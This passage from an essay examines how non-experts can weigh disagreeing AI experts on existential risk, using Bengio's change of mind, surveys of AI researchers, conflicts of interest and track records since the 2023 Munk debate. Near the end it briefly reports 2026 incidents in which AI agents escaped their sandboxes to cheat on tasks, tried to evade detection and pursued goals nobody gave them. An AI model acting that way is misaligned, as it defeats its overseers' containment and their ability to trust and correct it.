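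The principle allows you to predict which way your estimate will probably move. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat and 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. A mile ahead, you will see a sign if there is no waterfall. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and raise your estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance that you will see the sign and lower it to zero. The average of those two estimates, weighted by their chances, is still 8%.

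Seeing no sign would not justify a jump to 50%, because the absence of a sign is not evidence of how big the waterfall is. ChatGPT was similar evidence, informative about timing but much less so about danger. Any larger increase in Bengio's worry had to come from arguments about control and misuse, which listeners could examine without knowing when he had accepted them.

### What a late change does to an expert's authority

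Bengio's forecasts are an uncomfortable test of the same principle. He had given a 95% interval of 20 to 100 years for superhuman AI, and replaced it with 5 to 20. If the remaining 5% in each forecast is split evenly above and below the interval, his probability of superhuman AI within 20 years rose from 2.5% to 97.5%. His odds went from 1:39 to 39:1, a likelihood ratio of about 1,500. By Carlsmith's rule, he should originally have given himself at most a 1 in 39 chance of ever becoming so confident.

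ChatGPT and GPT-4 were surprising, but it is hard to believe that they were 1,500 times as likely in a world where superhuman AI is near as in one where it isn't. It is much more likely that Bengio's old range of dates was far too narrow, and the new one may be too. This is a reason to discount his dates. It is a weaker reason to doubt the direction in which he moved, and it doesn't make him less credible than colleagues who made the same mistake and haven't corrected it.

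Carlsmith had a similar experience. In a 2021 report he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, while giving a 65% chance to the kind of advanced system that could cause one. Together these figures implied about a 92% chance of surviving such systems if they arrived. He soon realised that he would be much more frightened in that situation than those odds suggested, and he more than doubled his estimate. He advises admitting the error by saying "oops" rather than staying near a bad number to look consistent.

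Carlsmith also describes expecting language models to improve quickly and still feeling a jolt when he used one. Bengio's worry developed in much the same way, since he had understood Russell's argument years before it troubled him. Carlsmith now tends to trust what he will feel later, because he will have seen more by then. But he allows for exceptions, such as a person with a phobia of flying, whose estimate of the chance of a crash will rise as soon as they board. An outsider can't easily tell whether Bengio was responding to new evidence or was more like the person with the phobia.

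One modest point in Bengio's favour is that he had to admit a mistake in public and question the value of his life's work. People often take this as a sign of honesty, which seems fair, but an honest expert can be wrong. In the worked example, suppose embarrassment halves the chance of an expert announcing an update, whether the claim is true or false. The 60% and 20% become 30% and 10%, and the ratio is still 3. Embarrassment makes the announcement stronger evidence only if it deters mistaken experts more than correct ones. If the figures were 30% and 5%, the ratio would double to 6. That could well happen, because a person with a lot to lose has good reason to check the evidence again, and Bengio did spend months resisting his conclusion.

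### What makes a convert persuasive

A convert's story may persuade an audience more or less than it should. In *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019) tested two explanations for the appeal of such stories: listeners may find converts more credible because they had something to lose by changing sides, or the story may make the convert's arguments seem stronger.

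In 2017 the researchers showed 727 American adults one of three edited videos of a talk by Mark Lynas, an environmental writer who had helped lead the movement against genetically modified crops and later came to support them. In a 90-second version, Lynas only made four points in favour of the crops, including that they need less insecticide and that their technology is safer and more precise than conventional breeding. In an 83-second version, he first described his old beliefs and called them myths, then made the same points. In a third version, lasting three and a quarter minutes, he also explained how he had changed his mind. He had noticed that he was defending the science on climate change while rejecting the science on these crops, and he went back to read the research.

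Both conversion videos raised viewers' ratings of the arguments by about 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the plain video. Neither had a detectable effect on how credible viewers found Lynas. In the main analysis of 597 people, the higher ratings were associated with a shift of 0.15 in attitudes towards the crops, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.75. The longer explanation did no better than the short one.

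The effect is small, and its cause is uncertain. Adding the study's other coefficients gives overall differences from the plain video of about 0.08 and 0.13. No group watched a speaker who rebutted the same myths but had never believed them, so the benefit may come from answering objections and not from the conversion. More than half of the people who saw the plain video also thought that Lynas had changed his mind, which weakens the comparison. And one of the questions about argument strength was whether the argument had made viewers feel confident about the crops, which is very close to measuring their attitude.

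Studies of Covid-19 vaccination point to other explanations. *Facing the Strain* (Conlin, Baker and colleagues, 2023) found that the speaker's credibility did explain the effect of conversion messages on the attitudes of highly hesitant people. *Re-Routing Persuasion* (Conlin, Kumble and colleagues, 2024) found that among unvaccinated people, a feeling of similarity to the speaker explained the effect, and found no evidence that argument strength played a role. The conversion messages improved attitudes but did not directly reduce resistance to getting vaccinated.

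None of these routes depends on the convert being right. Lyons and colleagues warn that people could use the same technique to damage public understanding of science. Lynas's earlier denial of his claim about insecticide may make the claim more striking, but it doesn't make it better supported. Someone moved by Bengio's story in Toronto could check their reaction by imagining an equally eminent researcher who had feared AI for years, studied GPT-4 and stopped worrying. If that story would have moved them much less, they need a reason for the difference.

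## Whom to believe when the experts disagree

People who cannot judge a subject for themselves have to judge the experts instead. Two of the experts at the Toronto debate had won the same prize for the same work. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) proposed five kinds of evidence a non-expert can use: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, what qualified outsiders think of each expert's competence, the expert's interests and biases, and the expert's track record. He thought track records might be the best evidence, but he did not expect all five together to settle every dispute.

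### The arguments

Sometimes a novice can check an argument's premises and see that they support its conclusion. More often the novice can't check the premises and can only watch how the experts argue. Goldman thinks this still helps, because an expert who answers every objection, while the opponent leaves some unanswered, probably knows the subject better. Quick and fluent answers are a much weaker sign, because coaching can produce them.

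Listeners could judge some of the arguments in the Munk Debate for themselves. They did not need training in neural networks to see that a machine could understand what people want without caring about it. But most of them had no way to check whether language models lack an essential component.

A listener's impression of who argued better in the debate is weak evidence of who is right, since two attentive listeners reached opposite verdicts. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt judged that LeCun and Mitchell had far weaker arguments and did not seem very familiar with standard topics in AI safety, such as the subgoals that help with almost any aim. He was mistaken about LeCun, who had argued with Russell over those subgoals in 2019. One commenter under the post thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but still moved towards Bengio, which was sensible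 because the commenter had already known and accepted those points.

### How many experts agree

The workshop show of hands behind Bengio's figure of 10 to 50% was about superhuman AI, so it doesn't show what other experts think of the danger. The voters were reinforcement learning researchers, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety. Their answers are weak evidence even about superhuman AI, because people at one workshop may not be typical of the field and can see how their colleagues vote.

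A survey from October 2023, four months after the debate, is a much better source. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The paper calls this high-level machine intelligence, and the combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2047. In a similar survey in 2022, the date was 2060, so the forecast moved 13 years closer in little more than a year.

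The date itself is uncertain because it depends on how the question was asked. The researchers asked half the participants how likely the event was by certain years, and asked the other half when it would reach certain probabilities. The first group's even-odds date was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. When the question was about automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, the date was 2116. The shift toward an earlier date is more reliable, since even the 34-year answer was sooner than the 37 years of the 2022 survey.

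The median participant gave a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The mean was 9%, and 38% of participants gave at least 10%. Between 41% and 51% gave at least 10% on three questions directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment.

These answers had not risen as timelines shortened. In 2022, 48% of participants had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and the mean had been 14%. The median stayed at 5%. AI researchers as a group therefore moved toward Bengio's view on timing but not on danger. The 2022 survey was smaller and covered fewer conferences, so the fall in the first two figures may not be real, but there is no sign of the rise we would expect if ChatGPT itself were strong evidence of danger.

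Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects several criticisms of the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part because participants had to assume in some questions that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Tim van Erven took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction named no mechanism. Margaret Mitchell of the company Hugging Face (not the Mitchell who took part in the debate) objected that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that junior people with less email were more likely to reply. Groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that often treats AI as an existential threat, had helped fund the organisation that ran the survey.

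Dietterich's objection applies to the question behind the 5% and 9% figures, which assumed that such machines will exist. Anyone who doubts this should multiply their answer by the chance that they will. But one of the direct questions about extinction didn't make this assumption, and the answers to it were no lower. Grace and colleagues also found that seniority made little difference to the estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Van Erven's point is harder to answer, because roughly 14% of the about 20,000 people invited replied, and nobody had to explain their numbers. The survey is good evidence that worry about extinction is common among AI researchers, but poor evidence that the right number is 5% rather than 1% or 20%.

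Grace and colleagues published the paper in October 2025, but the opinions in it are from 2023. They also mention that the median forecast for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, though those forecasts come from interested forecasters, not AI researchers. For 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists estimates from prominent individuals. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and Hinton has put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10 to 20%. A news story about alarm tends to feature people who are alarmed, so the list can't replace a new survey.

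### How far to defer

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that people should give their own view of a question no more weight than the view of any other equally capable person. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who is just as good at judging trees and has heard all his reasons, is 40% sure. An outsider should be 60% sure, and so should Adam and Beatrice, because neither has reason to think the other is more likely to be mistaken. Where real experts exist, a layperson should adopt their view almost entirely. Lewis compares the layperson to someone who has a sundial but can also read an atomic clock.

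His practical rule is to find the relevant experts, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. Having little confidence in an answer is different from thinking it improbable. A listener who later adopted the survey's figures would put the chance of catastrophe from high-level machine intelligence at about 5 to 9%, regardless of the speeches. This is lower than many safety researchers' estimates, but millions of times higher than the asteroid risk LeCun compared it to. Deferring to the balance of expert opinion therefore counts more against LeCun's comparison than against anything Bengio said on stage.

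But the estimate depends on which experts the listener defers to. Grace and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Karger and others asked several groups how likely AI is to drive humanity extinct by 2100. AI experts gave a median of 3%, about eight times the 0.38% given by superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting other events.

Lewis recognizes this problem. In the early 1940s, experts on explosives would have said that no bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said that one could. To choose between them, an outsider has to decide whether the question is really about explosives or about physics, which already requires some understanding of the subject. Lewis suggests watching who changes their mind when the two groups talk. If the physicists convince the explosives experts, and never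 the reverse, an outsider can side with the physicists.

Bengio belonged to the sceptical mainstream, read the safety researchers' work and joined them. But LeCun had heard the same arguments for at least as long and did not change his mind. To judge how much Bengio's change of mind should count, a listener would need to know how many researchers switched each way after engaging seriously with the other side.

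There is also some doubt about whether experts deserve deference on questions like this. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that under uncertainty their judgements are not significantly more likely to be true. That weakens the case for adopting the survey's figures. But Lewis asks anyone who rejects the experts, "How are you better?", and Mizrahi's evidence does not strengthen the case for trusting one's own figures instead.

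Lewis's best concession to independent judgement is that a community in which everyone deferred would never discover its mistakes. He recommends keeping two estimates, one based only on your own judgement and one that also takes everyone else's into account. He would have you share the first so that other people can learn from it, and act on the second. On AI danger, where surveys rest on unexplained guesses and the arguments are fairly easy to follow, the two estimates should probably influence each other more than Lewis allows.

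### Outside appraisals, and what builders know

Bengio ranks at or near the top by the usual measures of scientific standing. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* describes him as the most cited scientist alive. But LeCun shared the Turing Award with him, and other scientists cite both men for their work on neural networks. Awards and citations would help a listener decide whether to trust either man over a stranger on how neural networks learn, but they are nearly useless for choosing between the two on whether superhuman AI would be dangerous.

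Mitchell has questioned whether AI researchers are the right people to predict AI's effects. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public conversation in 2025, she and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, discussed why such predictions fail. Narayanan recalled Hinton's 2016 prediction that radiologists would soon be obsolete. He said researchers reduce a job to one measurable task, see AI improve at it quickly, and overlook the hundred other things the job involves. Mitchell agreed, and said that people in the 1980s had expected the same of programs built from doctors' rules. Grace and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their own participants are experts in AI, not in forecasting or in the non-technical forces that shape AI.

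This is right about predictions of what AI will do to a profession, where the people in the profession know more. For existential risk, who knows more depends on the step in the argument. Someone who builds AI systems is well placed to say what they can do, how they fail and whether anybody understands why, but has no special knowledge of whether rival companies will hold back, whether governments will act in time, or how well society would absorb a shock. LeCun was outside his field when he promised that people would not build dangerous machines, and Bengio was outside his when he predicted slow regulation. Mitchell's claim that society's layers of institutions would protect it was closer to her work on complex systems, but a general tendency towards resilience is weak evidence that society could withstand an opponent that plans around its defences.

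### Interests and biases

Interests can distort an honest opinion as well as tempt someone to lie. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

In June 2023 LeCun had the clearest conflict of interest, because he worked for Meta, which was developing AI. Von Wendt wondered whether LeCun's optimism was his true belief or came with the job. LeCun has since left Meta, which partly tests this. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he now builds "world models", which are meant to predict how the world will behave, at his start-up AMI. If his optimism had depended on Meta's interests, it should have weakened once he left, but *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026)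 reports that he still had "zero concerns" about human extinction in October 2026. The test is only partial because he now has his own AI company, which also gives him reason to dislike alarm about AI.

LeCun's new company gives him a motive to criticize language models. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he warned of a "big bubble explosion" at AI labs while raising $1 billion for his rival approach. He called language models inadequate long before he had a company to fund, so the motive can't explain why he first formed that opinion, but it may partly explain how strongly he states it.

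Bengio also launched his main venture, LawZero, after his change of mind. The nonprofit, which aims to build AI that is safe by design, started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In an October 2026 open letter, Bengio (2026) wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work and that he planned to secure billions more. Donors support such a project because they fear other people's AI and hope that his will be better. None of this could have influenced him in 2023, but it is a reason for more caution about what he has said since 2025, both about the danger and about his remedy.

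Mitchell's charge that doom makes good marketing came back in September 2026, after Hubinger said publicly that AI could kill everyone. Axios reports that many people took this for a blunder or for "fear marketing" by Anthropic, which was weeks away from selling shares to the public. But Hubinger had also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control, which doesn't fit the marketing charge well. The charge fits Bengio even less well, since in his October letter he urges researchers who care about safety to leave the leading AI companies, though he wants some of them to join groups like his. Mitchell has a small interest too, since she wrote a popular book on the limits of AI.

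### Track record

Goldman uses the example of an eclipse to explain how novices can check expertise they don't share. Only an expert can work out that an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether the expert was right. In June 2023 the debaters made several statements that gave a date or could otherwise be checked, and three and a half years later novices can check some of them in the same way.

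LeCun made the boldest prediction. He told The Hub he would bet that autoregressive language models, which produce text one piece at a time, would disappear within five years, replaced by more controllable systems that could reason and plan. The five years end in June 2028, so he has not lost. But in July 2026 he was still calling language models a dead end, which suggests they were not disappearing. His reason for the bet has also held up badly. He said in 2023 that language models could not reason, but in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Claude, Anthropic's language model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, to 76,000.

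LeCun has partly acknowledged this. Speaking in Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean news report). He also said there that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, although in 2023 he had called such models "intrinsically unsafe".

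Bengio thought AI still lacked deliberate reasoning, and that finding it might take a few years or might take decades. Within two years developers were selling "reasoning models" that work through a problem step by step before answering, and the proof is strong evidence that the gap has narrowed a great deal, at least in mathematics. Bengio deserves little credit for accuracy, because almost any result would have fitted so wide a range, but he deserves some for insisting that a few years was possible when Mitchell thought human-level AI was too distant to worry about.

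Bengio's estimate of 5 to 20 years, counted from the summer of 2023, runs from 2028 to 2043, so it can't be judged yet. Tegmark told Griffiths in 2023 that many people thought superhuman intelligence would arrive in two years or even one, and those shorter forecasts have already proved wrong.

Mitchell doubted that AI would become "capable enough and autonomous enough" in the near future to replace every aspect of what people do. Read literally, that prediction has been right so far. But she also described the systems of 2023 as tools with no agency, and supported this with the CAPTCHA story, in which a person had to do everything for GPT-4. That description is now out of date. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody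 had given them. Bengio is not neutral, but LeCun accepts that agents went rogue and disputes only why.

AI researchers in general also expected at least one milestone too late. In the 2023 survey, they placed only a few milestones more than ten years away, including solving a problem such as the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of such a problem came within about three years, though it may not strictly meet the survey's definition because a human mathematician contributed to it. On this milestone, someone who deferred to the profession's dates in 2023 would have done worse than someone who took Bengio's short timelines seriously.

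Correctly predicting how fast AI improves is little evidence of being right about its danger, since a person can be right about the pace and wrong about whether people can control it. The fact that no catastrophe had happened by December 2026 also does little to support LeCun's position, since Bengio's warning concerned superhuman AI. If a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so a track record on that question can only count against the people who are worried.

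Smaller predictions about safety are easier to check. LeCun told Griffiths that developers would keep early systems "in the sandbox", an isolated environment on a computer, and make them smarter step by step. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes after the incidents of 2026. He may well be right, and his account of engineering would lead one to expect leaks that people notice and repair. But the containment he had counted on failed while the systems were still well short of superhuman, which should lower a listener's confidence in his assurance that developers will build only what they can make safe.

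### Bengio's second change of mind

Bengio sounds more alarmed now than he did in 2023. "We're losing control," he told AFP (2026) in September. His October letter tells a simpler story of his change of mind. He writes that when ChatGPT came out, the "cognitive dissonance became too much" and he felt at that moment that he had no choice. In 2023 he said that he had looked for the chatbot's failures at first and had taken months to change his mind. The 2023 account is better evidence because he gave it closer to the events and it flatters him less.

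In the same letter, Bengio writes of LawZero that he has "never been more confident" of reaching AI that people can keep under control. Anyone who raised their estimate of the danger because Bengio became worried has to consider lowering it now that he has become more hopeful about a solution.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that Bengio had an 80% chance of expressing such confidence by late 2026 if LawZero's approach is sound, and a 50% chance if it isn't, because founders who are recruiting staff and raising money usually sound confident. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so a listener who thought the approach had an even chance of working should move to 62%. The ratio of 3 for his first update would take the same listener to 75%. The difference comes from his interest in the project, not from the direction in which he changed his mind.

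LeCun was similarly confident in his own unbuilt design in 2023. Bengio's side considered an untested design a poor reason not to worry, and they should judge LawZero's design the same way until it has results.

Bengio is newly confident that a safe design is possible, but he does not present this as a reason to worry less. In the same letter, he writes that no company is prepared to build AI safely and that he does not expect enough regulation in time. A listener who accepts all of this should think a solution is more likely to exist than before, but should lower their estimate of the danger only to the extent that they expect the leading companies to adopt it before they build something they can't control.
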